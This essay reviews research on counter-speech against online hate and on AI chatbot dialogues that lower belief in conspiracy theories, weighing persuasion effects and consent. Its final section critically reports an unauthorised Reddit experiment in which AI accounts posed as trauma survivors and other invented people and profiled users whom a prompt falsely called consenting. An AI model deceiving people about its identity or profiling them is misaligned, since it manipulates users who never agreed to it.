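Much hateful speech never states its main claim. Caponetto and Cepollaro (2023) note in *The Philosophy of Counter Language* that toxic speech can work implicitly. For example, the remark "Even the Syrian in my office works hard" presupposes that Syrians are usually lazy. Answering either "Yes, he does" or "No, he doesn't" leaves that assumption unchallenged.

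In Stockholm University's *Wedberg Lectures 2022* (2022), the philosopher Rae Langton explained how such assumptions spread. Her example is "Even George could win", which presupposes that George is a poor candidate. If the hearers say nothing, the conversation continues as though everyone accepted this. Langton, following the philosopher David Lewis, calls this adjustment accommodation. A hearer can stop it by asking "Wait a minute, what do you mean 'even'?", a move called blocking, which forces the speaker to defend the assumption openly or drop it.

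Speakers can acquire authority in the same way. A man who announces in a comment thread who belongs in the country and who doesn't has no official power to decide this, but if everybody lets it pass, he starts to count in that thread as someone who may lay down such rules. Langton argues that hearers can undo this retroactively by blocking, which means denying his authority to make the claim rather than arguing that the claim is false. A speech act fails unless certain conditions hold, just as a will is void unless it meets the legal formalities. Hearers supply some of the conditions for hateful speech by going along with it, so if they refuse, the words remain on the screen but no longer rank anybody as inferior.

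The philosopher Mary Kate McGowan objects that some conversational norms are easier to introduce than to reverse. *Can 'More Speech' Counter Ignorant Speech?* calls this "stickiness" and extends it from hateful speech to ordinary false claims about policy. Once people in a thread have spent an hour discussing whether Syrians are lazy, questioning the word "even" may come too late. If McGowan is right, speed matters a great deal, and software can reply within a minute.

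A fast reply is useful only if it counts as a block, and a machine may lack the standing to block. Silence helps the speaker because the hearers could have objected and chose not to. Nobody takes a bot's silence as agreement, so a bot that objects has no agreement to withdraw. But a block also makes other people notice the assumption, so they can no longer accept it without thinking. For this second effect, it hardly matters whether a machine or a neighbour asks "Why 'even'?"

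Other kinds of counter-speech do depend on the speaker. *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech* (Langton, 2026) explores the idea that ordinary speech acts need powers that rules confer on people, just as wills and marriages do, and misfire without them. "I stand with Muslim women" looks like such an act. It commits the speaker to taking a side when that requires sacrifice, and a machine that produces the sentence cannot keep that commitment.

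A bot can, however, get standing from its deployer. When a platform's official account tells a user that a comment breaks the platform's rules, readers have reason to take this as the platform's position, whether a person or a bot wrote it. An anonymous bot has no such source of standing. People can lack standing too. According to the same article on ignorant speech, members of an attacked group who answer back may not have the authority to do it effectively.

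### Experiments with bystanders

*Echoes of Norms* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how readers see a counter-speech bot. Its participants were 52 people aged 18 to 27 in China, nearly all of them students. They were interested in sensitive topics and opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent. Each used a mock-up of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and picked eight questions. Under every question, they read some neutral answers and a hateful one, filled in a short survey, and then saw a reply from Civilbot, an account labelled as the platform's. They could like the reply or write their own before a second survey.

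GPT-5 had written the replies in advance, using eight strategies, one for each combination of form (question or statement), tone (friendly or hostile) and appeal (to reasons or to feelings). Every participant saw all eight in random order.

On a five-point scale, participants gave Civilbot 3.33 for credibility and 3.31 for overall agreement, but only 2.84 for the strength of its reasons. In interviews, many described its arguments as formulaic or irrelevant. Replies that appealed to reasons scored higher than replies that appealed to feelings on both quality and acceptance (p < 0.001 for each). Wang and colleagues found a clear advantage when the tone was friendly but could not detect one when it was hostile. Friendly questions that appealed to feelings did especially badly.

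The interviews bear on the problem of standing. One participant dismissed the bot's declarations of solidarity because it was "just a void machine", whereas "If a real person says it, I believe they mean it." Another thought people would accept a robot's verdict because they don't usually argue with robots. Participants also disliked hostility from the bot, though their own replies tended to be hostile. They seem to have wanted the bot to behave like an official while they remained free to be angry.

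Good replies gave some participants a starting point for their own. After Civilbot objected to a post that called Koreans stingy, one person thought of examples to use in a reply. Others felt that the bot had dealt with the matter and that they only needed to press "like". Poor replies also divided people. One participant reasoned that the AI "knows this topic better than me, yet it performs poorly", and did not know what to do. Another wrote a comment because Civilbot had missed the point. Wang and colleagues suggest that confident people step in to correct a bad reply, while less confident people conclude that the task is too hard.

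These four reactions come from interviews, so they show what can happen but not how often. People's confidence in answering hate and their willingness to take part rose only slightly after they saw the replies, and none of the three reply features significantly affected either measure. Every participant saw a bot reply every time, so the study cannot separate the effect of the replies from the effect of answering the same survey questions twice. It also included no human replies for comparison.

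In July 2022, Jia and Schumann (2025, *Tackling hate speech online*) showed British adults a Twitter thread in which user B attacked user A with an anti-Chinese comment. Four groups each saw a different reply from user C, who told B that such views were wrong, called on others to intervene, changed the subject, or insulted B. Another group saw no reply. The 246 participants rated how likely they were to do each of eight things, such as reporting the comment, comforting A, sharing the attack or ignoring the exchange.

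Jia and Schumann predicted nine effects and found one. People who saw C change the subject were more inclined to ignore the thread, averaging 4.16 out of 5 against 3.62 in the group that saw no reply (p = 0.007). The other replies did not encourage people to help, and the insult did not encourage them to pile on. The civil, educational reply also had a high average for ignoring the thread, 4.10, but Jia and Schumann had not predicted this and did not test it separately. It resembles the reaction of the Civilbot participants who felt that somebody had already dealt with the matter. This would be an awkward result for a deployer who hopes to draw people in, because people have less reason to help when the agent does the job well.

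The experiment had about 50 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.57 standard deviations or more, several times larger than the effects that field experiments have found on authors. It therefore rules out a large effect of one reply on what readers intend to do, but it could have missed a modest one. It also couldn't detect effects that build up over months of seeing people object.

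### Organised groups in real threads

Garland and colleagues studied a longer period and a much larger audience. Before Germany's 2017 federal election, the far-right group Reconquista Germanica (RG) organised attacks on politicians and journalists, giving daily orders to perhaps 5,000 active members. In late April 2018 the television host Jan Böhmermann prompted the founding of an opposing group, Reconquista Internet (RI), whose members agreed to answer with "love and reason". It soon had 62,000 registered users, though within a few months only 4,000 to 5,000 were active.

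The researchers collected 181,370 conversations, containing 1.2 million tweets, that took place between 2015 and 2018 in reply to posts by 23 prominent German accounts. A classifier trained on millions of tweets by members of both groups labelled each tweet as hate, counter-speech or neither. Its scores agreed closely with human ratings. Before RI started work, about 30% of tweets were hateful and 13% were counter-speech. By autumn 2018, hate had fallen to about 25% and counter-speech had risen to 21–22%.

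Part of this change is addition, because the shares include the members' own tweets. Suppose 30 of 100 tweets are hateful and 13 are counter-speech. If RI members add 11 tweets of counter-speech and nobody else does anything differently, counter-speech rises to 24 of 111 tweets, or 21.6%, and hate falls to 30 of 111, or 27.0%. Addition alone could produce the whole rise in counter-speech and three of the five percentage points by which hate fell. An automated agent could produce the same statistics by itself, without changing any reader's mind. People who opened those threads would still have seen a different mix of opinion, which the theory about norms requires, but with an agent the mix could give them a false impression of what most people think.

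The daily figures are more informative about how people reacted. Before RG organised, days with more counter-speech tended to be followed by days with less hate. While RG was active and had no organised opponent, they tended to be followed by days with more hate. After RI formed, more counter-speech was again associated with less hate the next day, and also with more counter-speech. Garland and colleagues think that isolated people give up when attacked and that having company keeps them going. The tweets most typical of RI, which often likened the far right to Nazis, tended to draw hateful responses, while milder ones tended to draw further counter-speech.

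Garland and colleagues do not claim that RI caused any of this. They had no comparable country without an RI, and there were large far-right rallies in the summer of 2018 and a large counter-rally in Berlin that October. For several months in between, almost every kind of tweet preceded more hate. According to Schirch and colleagues, a separate qualitative study of the same two groups, based on 709 Facebook comments, found that RI's members often copied the hostile tone they had set out to oppose.

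Smaller studies also find that counter-speech changes the discussion around a post more than it changes the post's author. Alkiviadou summarises research on Facebook comments about Roma in Slovakia. Counter-speech did not significantly change the original posters' behaviour, but pro-Roma statements in the threads increased and other bystanders added counter-speech of their own. She also reports that regular interventions by #iamhere, the international network that grew out of #jagärhär, changed the tone and structure of comment threads. Jia and Schumann cite research on the network's German branch, #ichbinhier, which found that members' comments inspired more reasoned discussion than counter-speech by outsiders.

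Schirch and colleagues note that only a small minority of #iamhere's thousands of volunteers take part in any given week, so somebody might understandably want software to fill the gap. But when twenty volunteers comment under an article, a reader correctly learns that at least twenty people object, whereas the reader would learn only that one deployer objects from twenty comments by an agent.

### The Nigerian trial

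The best causal evidence on audiences comes from the Nigerian trial in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, which tested broadcast messages from celebrities rather than replies by an AI. Each of the 73,136 participants had posted, reposted or liked ethnic hate at least twice. The researchers grouped users who often mentioned each other and randomly assigned most members of each group to the same condition. From late November 2023 to mid-April 2024, X showed users in the treatment condition a 42-second video advertisement by Nigerian celebrities.

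Hateful posts and reposts fell by an estimated 2.5% on average among everyone assigned to see the video (p = 0.032). Only 45.8% of them received it, and the estimated fall among those people was 5.5%. About 75% of the reduction lasted through the four months of tracking after the campaign. None of the experiments with single replies has shown an effect on hate that lasted as long in as large a sample.

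Users in the treatment group also posted 4.6% less overall, so hate did not become a smaller share of their posts. The 2021 empathy experiment had the same ambiguity. Hateful posts fell by 3.2% among the half of users who had previously posted the smaller share of hate, but did not change significantly among the more hateful half. This pattern fits the idea of a movable middle, although a significant result in only one half does not prove that the halves differ.

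The researchers also tracked 400 accounts outside the trial that had posted hate and that participants had often reposted. By chance, some of these accounts had a larger share of their audience in the treatment group than others. Each additional percentage point of audience in the treatment group reduced participants' reposts of the account's hate by 2.9% (p = 0.019). Reposts by people outside the trial fell by 2.1%, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

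The researchers scale these estimates up to the actual audience shares and report that the campaign cut reposts of hate from the most exposed accounts by about 53%. This figure assumes that the effect estimated for a one-point change in audience share holds over a much wider range, and it is far larger than the direct effect of a few per cent. The researchers suggest that X's ranking system magnified the change by showing posts to fewer people once engagement dropped. If so, a campaign can limit the reach of people it cannot persuade by persuading their audiences to stop spreading hate.

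### Weighing the author against the readers

A reply's small effect on each reader can add up to more than its large effect on the post's author. Suppose a reply moves each reader one hundredth as far as it moves the author. The combined effect on readers equals the effect on the author at 100 readers and is twice as large at 200. In general, if each reader moves by a fraction *k* of the author's movement, the combined effect on *N* readers is *kN* times the effect on the author.

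Few automated replies reach that many readers. The median Grok reply in *@GROKSET* had 44 views, and even if every view were a reading, the combined effect on readers would be 0.44 times the effect on the author. A deployer who cares about readers therefore has a reason to answer only posts with large audiences, as several participants in the Civilbot study recommended. Larger audiences also multiply harm, so a reply that slightly discourages each bystander from speaking up does more damage when more people read it.

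The value of *k* is a guess, and it will be hard to measure experimentally. If a reply moves the author by 0.2 standard deviations and a reader by one hundredth of that, the effect on the reader is 0.002. A trial would need about four million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Effects on readers could make up most of what counter-speech achieves and still have gone undetected in every study so far, or they could be zero. The sum also treats all movement as equally valuable, but stopping one man who posts fifty slurs a week may be worth more than making two hundred people slightly less tolerant of slurs.

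A deployer who judges replies by their total effect will write for the readers whenever their interests conflict with those of the post's author, as they sometimes will. One Civilbot participant observed that a reply that addresses the author's motive more closely may be less relevant to everyone else. For example, a lonely nineteen-year-old might repeat something vile about migrants. A patient reply about what is troubling him might get through to him but bore the audience, while a witty one might delight two hundred people but convince him that decent society despises him. If the agent sends the witty reply, it is hard to say whether it is arguing with him or using him to address others.

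The nineteen-year-old posted in public, which counts in the deployer's favour, because people who argue in public often address the audience rather than their opponent. Candidates in a televised debate do this to win over voters, and nobody thinks they wrong each other, but they both agreed to the debate and have the same chance to persuade the voters. The nineteen-year-old gets a notification and a message that calls him "you" and seems to invite an answer, from an agent whose deployer may not care what he answers.

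The deployer can also reach the readers without addressing the man who wrote the post. Alkiviadou notes that some counter-speakers copy a hateful post to another forum and discuss it there, and the Nigerian campaign reached its audience through advertisements. A deployer who replies to him directly therefore needs a justification for involving him, and the benefit to two hundred other people may not be enough.

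## What longer conversations with an AI do to false beliefs

An opt-in dialogue has no audience and gives the AI several minutes to make its case. In several experiments, such conversations lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by more than half a standard deviation. For comparison, the empathetic replies in the 2021 Twitter experiment changed behaviour by 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations.

### The DebunkBot procedure

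Most of this research follows a procedure from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants in an online survey describe a conspiracy theory they find convincing and explain what persuaded them. A language model condenses each participant's answers into one statement, such as "NASA staged the moon landings." The participant then rates the statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).

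The chatbot receives the participant's explanation and rating, and an instruction to persuade them to stop believing the theory. It rebuts the participant's reasons, and the participant replies. They continue for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs*. The participant then rates the same statement again. A control group talks to the chatbot about an unrelated topic.

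The 2024 study reported that GPT-4 Turbo reduced the average belief rating among 2,190 believers by about 20%, and that the effect was still there two months later. Someone whose rating falls by 20%, from 80 to 64, still thinks the theory is more likely true than false. A fact-check of a sample of the chatbot's arguments found 99% of them true, according to the Science Media Centre.

In June 2026, *Science* published a warning about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team's code did not apply the paper's screening criteria and that a merging error had added spurious rows to the public dataset. The team reported that correcting the analysis did not change the direction, significance or substantive size of the results. The corrected data files, posted in September, reduce the number of believers in the main analyses to 2,044. Most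 follow-up studies come from the same group of researchers, so independent replications are valuable. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

### Evidence, rapport and length

A chatbot might change minds because its evidence is good, because people think a machine is neutral, or because it is patient and polite. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations by removing one feature at a time. They ran the first experiment with GPT-4 and 1,290 believers, and the second with GPT-5.2 and 903.

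| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 10.9 |
| 1 | AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| 1 | Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | AI instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
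| 2 | Standard | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| 2 | Unrelated topic (control) | 1.4 |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Under that ban, the AI still told people their theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about people affected by the events in question, such as the victims of 9/11. This approach is close to the empathetic counter-speech that researchers tested on Twitter and X.

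Costello and his co-authors also had a language model score the AI's opening messages for different persuasion strategies. For each standard deviation increase in the strategy's use, belief fell by a further 4.9 points for facts and evidence and 3.2 points for sources and expert opinion. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy made no detectable difference. These are correlations, and they could partly arise because the AI finds more evidence against weak theories, which people may also give up more easily. The experimental comparison avoids this problem, but the ban removed facts, sources and reasoning together, so their effects can't be separated.

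The other versions may still change the effect slightly, because the first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, which is more than half of the standard effect. The results show that a large effect does not require a neutral-seeming AI, a friendly exchange or long replies, but warning people beforehand, for example, could still reduce it by a few points.

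The single tailored message kept an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation (95% interval, 58% to 101%). This is encouraging for counter-speech because an agent replying to a stranger may get only one chance. But the messages in these experiments were much longer than a typical social media reply. In the first experiment, the standard AI wrote 1,226 words per conversation, or about 400 per message, and even the version with short replies wrote almost 200 per message.

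Most people remained believers. In the second experiment, 23% of those who started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it after a full conversation, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

### Beliefs that ought to be harder to change

People may give up a theory about the moon landings more easily than one tied to their religion, their party or their dislike of a group. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, with 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. The study was published by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism. Some participants talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about their theory, others talked with it about working from home, and a third group read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

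The conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the unrelated chat and by 9.3 points compared with the warning alone. This implies that the warning lowered belief by about four points, so denouncing a belief achieved much less than refuting it. The conversation had a smaller effect on the most conspiratorial quarter of participants and on those who liked Jews least.

A month later, people who had discussed their theory with the AI still rated the theory 12 points lower than at the start, which is 80% of their original drop. But the control group's belief had also drifted down by then. Accounting for this, Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49% of the effect remained.

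The conversations did not significantly change how favourably participants as a whole rated Jews, but most had not rated them unfavourably to begin with. Among the 266 participants who had given unfavourable ratings, the rating rose by 7.3 points compared with the control group. The researchers could no longer detect this improvement when they compared the assigned groups a month later. An AI may therefore correct a false claim about a group without doing much to reduce the hostility behind it.

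*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between opinions and feelings. The researchers asked 527 Americans to argue about a political issue with an AI or to write an essay alone. People who defended their own view against an AI moved further towards the other side's position than essay writers did (p = 0.017). They may also have warmed more towards political opponents, but this difference was less certain (p = 0.058) and disappeared when the researchers combined all the formats. Only 58 people wrote essays, so the comparison is weak.

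Conversations with an AI reduced belief in election fraud even among partisans. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments before the 2024 US presidential election with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. One version of the AI focused on information and another tailored its replies to the participant's values. Both reduced belief more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and neither did better than the other. Both versions also fact-checked the participant's claims, so the result does not show that appeals to values can replace evidence. The strongest deniers changed their views the most, unlike the most antisemitic participants in the ADL study.

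An AI has little evidence to use against new conspiracy theories. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited 472 people within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 people within days of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with an AI lowered participants' belief in their own theories by 7.0 and 7.5 points respectively compared with an unrelated chat, roughly half the effect on older theories in the earlier studies.

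After the attempt on Trump, almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. The AI relied less on evidence and reasoning than it had with older theories, and more often urged caution, asked what would count as evidence, and recommended credible sources. People became less sure of a plot but no more trusting of the official explanation, which hardly existed yet. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in that case the AI argued much as it did against older theories.

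Some participants read a list of the known facts instead of talking to the AI. The conversations beat the list by 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 in the Kirk experiment, so the list by itself achieved little. The ADL study suggests that this is because people have many different reasons for such beliefs. Of the claims that participants made in support of the "Great Replacement" theory, which holds that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians, 60% were each made by only one participant. A fact sheet can't anticipate so many different reasons, but an AI can answer the ones a person has just given it.

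Costello, Rabb and colleagues also tested whether the conversations made people more sceptical of the next conspiracy theory. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found another gunman on his property. People who had talked to the AI about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan and found no such effect, although general conspiracy beliefs were 3.3 points lower (p = 0.044). The researchers had preregistered only the Kirk follow-up, so the evidence for a wider benefit is weak.

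### AI against skilled human persuaders

If AI persuades people mainly through evidence, a knowledgeable person should be able to do the same. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, chatted by text with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI. They instructed the AI systems, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, to provide plenty of information.

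The best human persuaders could win £1,000, and most had time to prepare. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. Forty-three of them returned for a second round after eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

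| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters, and no individual human persuader did better than the AI's average once the researchers allowed for chance. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

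The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across the 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so making more claims did not necessarily leave people better informed.

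This result seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, where halving the length of the replies did not detectably reduce their persuasive effect. But those shorter replies were still almost four times as long as the restricted AI's. An AI can probably write much less and remain almost as persuasive, provided it has enough room for evidence.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Their partner was either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also had to type, so they couldn't use their voices or facial expressions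 to persuade.

Most of these effects faded. A median of ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A deployer who wants lasting change in people's policy views may therefore have to keep returning to the same people.

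### Criticism from the transcripts

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that ratings before and after a conversation are too narrow a measure of persuasion. They draw on their analysis of transcripts from the 2024 DebunkBot conversations, in which the chatbot produced 1.4 million words from one paragraph of instructions.

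Wardle and colleagues found that resistance was central to how the participants most invested in their theories responded to the chatbot. One was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses". Others treated the chatbot as a gullible person who believed whatever officials said, and some argued that liberals program all chatbots. They conclude that people's ideas about the machine affect how they receive its arguments. One person might take a message as expert advice and another might take it as a corporate script, but most experiments do not ask participants what they think they are talking to.

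Ratings also give little information about people who resist, who may come away more convinced of the theory or more suspicious of AI in general. It is also unclear from a lower rating whether someone weighed the evidence or deferred to a machine that sounded authoritative.

*Just the Facts* answers part of this criticism. In the first experiment, participants who called their theory very or extremely important to their worldview still lowered their rating by 8.0 points on average. In the second, the effect was 9.8 points for such participants and 14.7 for everyone else, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.112). Investment in a belief may well make people harder to persuade, as the transcripts suggest, but on average it does not prevent them from being persuaded.

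Trust in AI mattered too, though not enough to explain the results. Costello and his co-authors pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that the effect grew by about two points for each step on a seven-point trust scale. The effect was still 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the effect persisted when participants believed they were talking to a human expert, which is evidence against simple deference to machines as the explanation.

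The ratings seem fairly reliable. Belief fell by similar amounts when participants rated their theory before explaining their evidence, and when the statement they rated left that evidence out. The ADL study also makes it unlikely that participants were merely telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, because the bare warning made the researchers' opinion just as obvious but had much less effect.

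Wardle and colleagues also object that researchers cannot control a treatment that takes a different course in every conversation. This limits what researchers can learn about individual arguments, as it does in trials of psychotherapy, but it does not invalidate the average effect. The worry about hardened beliefs is more serious, because average belief can fall sharply even if a minority became more certain. Researchers could check this simply by comparing how many people became more certain in the treated and control groups, and they could interview the angriest participants to find out what they took away from the experience.

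### Why replies on X have weaker effects

The people in the two kinds of experiment differ, though perhaps less than one might expect. Participants in *Just the Facts* signed up without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out, so they were not a group of doubters looking for a reason to change their minds. But they were paid survey-takers with more education than the average American, whereas the people in the trials on X had just posted something hateful.

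Attention probably matters more, because a paid participant reads and answers the AI's messages, while someone on X can ignore a reply. Suppose a conversation lowers belief by 13 points, as in the laboratory, but only one in twenty people who receive a reply agrees to have one. The average fall among all recipients is then 0.65 points. Rabb and colleagues call engagement a central challenge for this reason. The public DebunkBot website had drawn more than 100,000 visitors by 2025, according to Pioneers of AI's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?*, but visitors may be curious sceptics rather than believers.

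The content of the messages differed too. The replies on X were mostly short appeals to empathy or warnings, and the DebunkBot experiments suggest that both the approach and the length limit an AI's ability to change beliefs. Even Hackenburg and colleagues' restricted AI made about two checkable claims in each of its six 55-word messages. DebunkBot also asks people for their reasons before it argues, while an agent on X usually has only the post, which may contain nothing to refute if it is an insult rather than a claim.

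Privacy could make it easier for people to back down. Someone who admits a mistake on X does so in front of their followers and could lose standing with them, a risk they don't face in a private conversation with a chatbot. None of the experiments above varied whether other people could see the conversation, so this explanation remains untested.

Finally, the two kinds of experiment measured different things: one measured what people believe, and the other what they post. A person can lower his rating of a false belief from 80 to 65 and keep posting the same links. The Reddit users in Foote and colleagues' trial talked to a chatbot willingly but did not become significantly less toxic, so attention and willingness to talk may not be enough to change what people post. That chatbot, however, addressed toxic behaviour rather than a false belief.

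Other evidence suggests that conversations can affect what people do, at least briefly. The donations in Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment were real, if small. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report that debunking had a large positive effect on the mock social media posts that participants then wrote. But participants had no audience to please when writing these posts, and they had been unsure about the theory before the conversation.

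An experiment that varied the setting while keeping the people and the evidence the same could separate these explanations. Researchers would recruit X users who had recently shared a particular false claim and who agreed to let the team track their posts and to answer occasional surveys on many subjects. They would then randomly assign them to one of five groups:

- no contact
- a short public reply containing the best evidence against the claim
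- the same reply with an invitation to a private conversation with an AI
- payment to have that conversation in private
- payment to have it publicly in the thread

For the next three months, the team would measure how much people believed the claim and how often they shared it. The team would include everyone in each group in the results, even those who ignored the reply or the invitation.

If the paid private conversation changed beliefs but not posts, the gap would come mainly from what researchers measure. If it changed both while the invitation changed neither, the obstacle would be getting people to take part. A weaker result for the public conversation would suggest that the audience had reduced the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of 0.65 points, the researchers would need about 9,000 people in each group, assuming that ratings varied as much as they did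 at the start of the first *Just the Facts* experiment. The people in such a panel would also have agreed to take part in research, so they might react more mildly to an unsolicited reply than people who had not.

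## Consent of people who did not ask to be answered

People in the DebunkBot experiments signed up, knew they were talking to an AI and could stop whenever they liked. Someone who gets an unsolicited reply on a social network has agreed to much less. They may have agreed to be answered in public, to be answered by a machine, to be profiled (having their past posts studied to tailor the reply) or to be a research subject, but agreeing to one of these does not imply agreeing to the others. For example, a woman who posts an opinion and asks for counterarguments has agreed to replies, but not to having someone work out her ethnicity.

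Research ethics has the most developed standard for consent. Trott's *Informed consent is central to research ethics* takes this standard from the Belmont Report. A US committee wrote the report in 1978 after the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Under this standard, people must receive the relevant information, understand it and decide without undue pressure. Ethics committees sometimes allow researchers to deceive participants, but typically only if the risk is low, the research is valuable and the researchers promptly debrief participants by telling them what really happened and why.

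### The r/changemyview experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion they hold and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them. The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI content and bots.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum. The accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers' unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. They randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. In the generic method, language models saw only the post. In the personalised method, another model first read the poster's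 last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the "community aligned" method, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote in the forum's style. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, a language model picked one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it, usually after about 15 minutes.

Although nobody had asked users for their consent, the instructions for the profiling model stated that they had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports.

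The accounts also used invented identities. One posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a third as an employee of a domestic violence shelter. Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them and found that the account claimed a personal identity or experience in 42.9%. A language model labelled the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed found no systematic errors when they checked 100 cases.

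The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports the university's position that the lead researcher began the experiment only after leaving in September 2024, and that responsibility therefore lies with the researchers.

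The researchers informed the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator, but the university replied that the risks were "minimal" and the insights too important to suppress. Ordinary members learned of the experiment on 26 April, when the moderators announced it. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands.

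The researchers at first defended the experiment, then decided not to publish the results and apologized. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the apparent profiling, though she had not opened a formal investigation.

### Why the comparison with people is weak

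The draft reports that 18.0% of personalised AI comments, 16.8% of generic ones and 9.0% of community-aligned ones earned a delta, compared with 2.7% of human comments. But the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters. The human figure includes everyone who chose to comment, however little effort they made, whereas each AI comment was selected from 16 drafts.

The researchers also discarded posts that later disappeared from the forum, which cut their sample from 1,061 posts to 478. If the three groups were of equal size, about 70 of the remaining posts led to a delta, or 14.6%. If none of the discarded posts led to one, the rate for all 1,061 would be 6.6%. That is still above the human figure, but the draft doesn't make clear whether the researchers filtered the human comments in the same way.

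The invented biographies also complicate the comparison, because a person who falsely claimed to be a trauma counsellor might have earned more deltas too. Posters may also award a delta partly as a courtesy to someone who made a good point, and nobody asked them a month later what they believed. The AI was probably a capable persuader in this forum, since with two of the three methods it had a higher success rate than at least 96% of experienced commenters. But the claim that it was three to six times as persuasive as people is unreliable.

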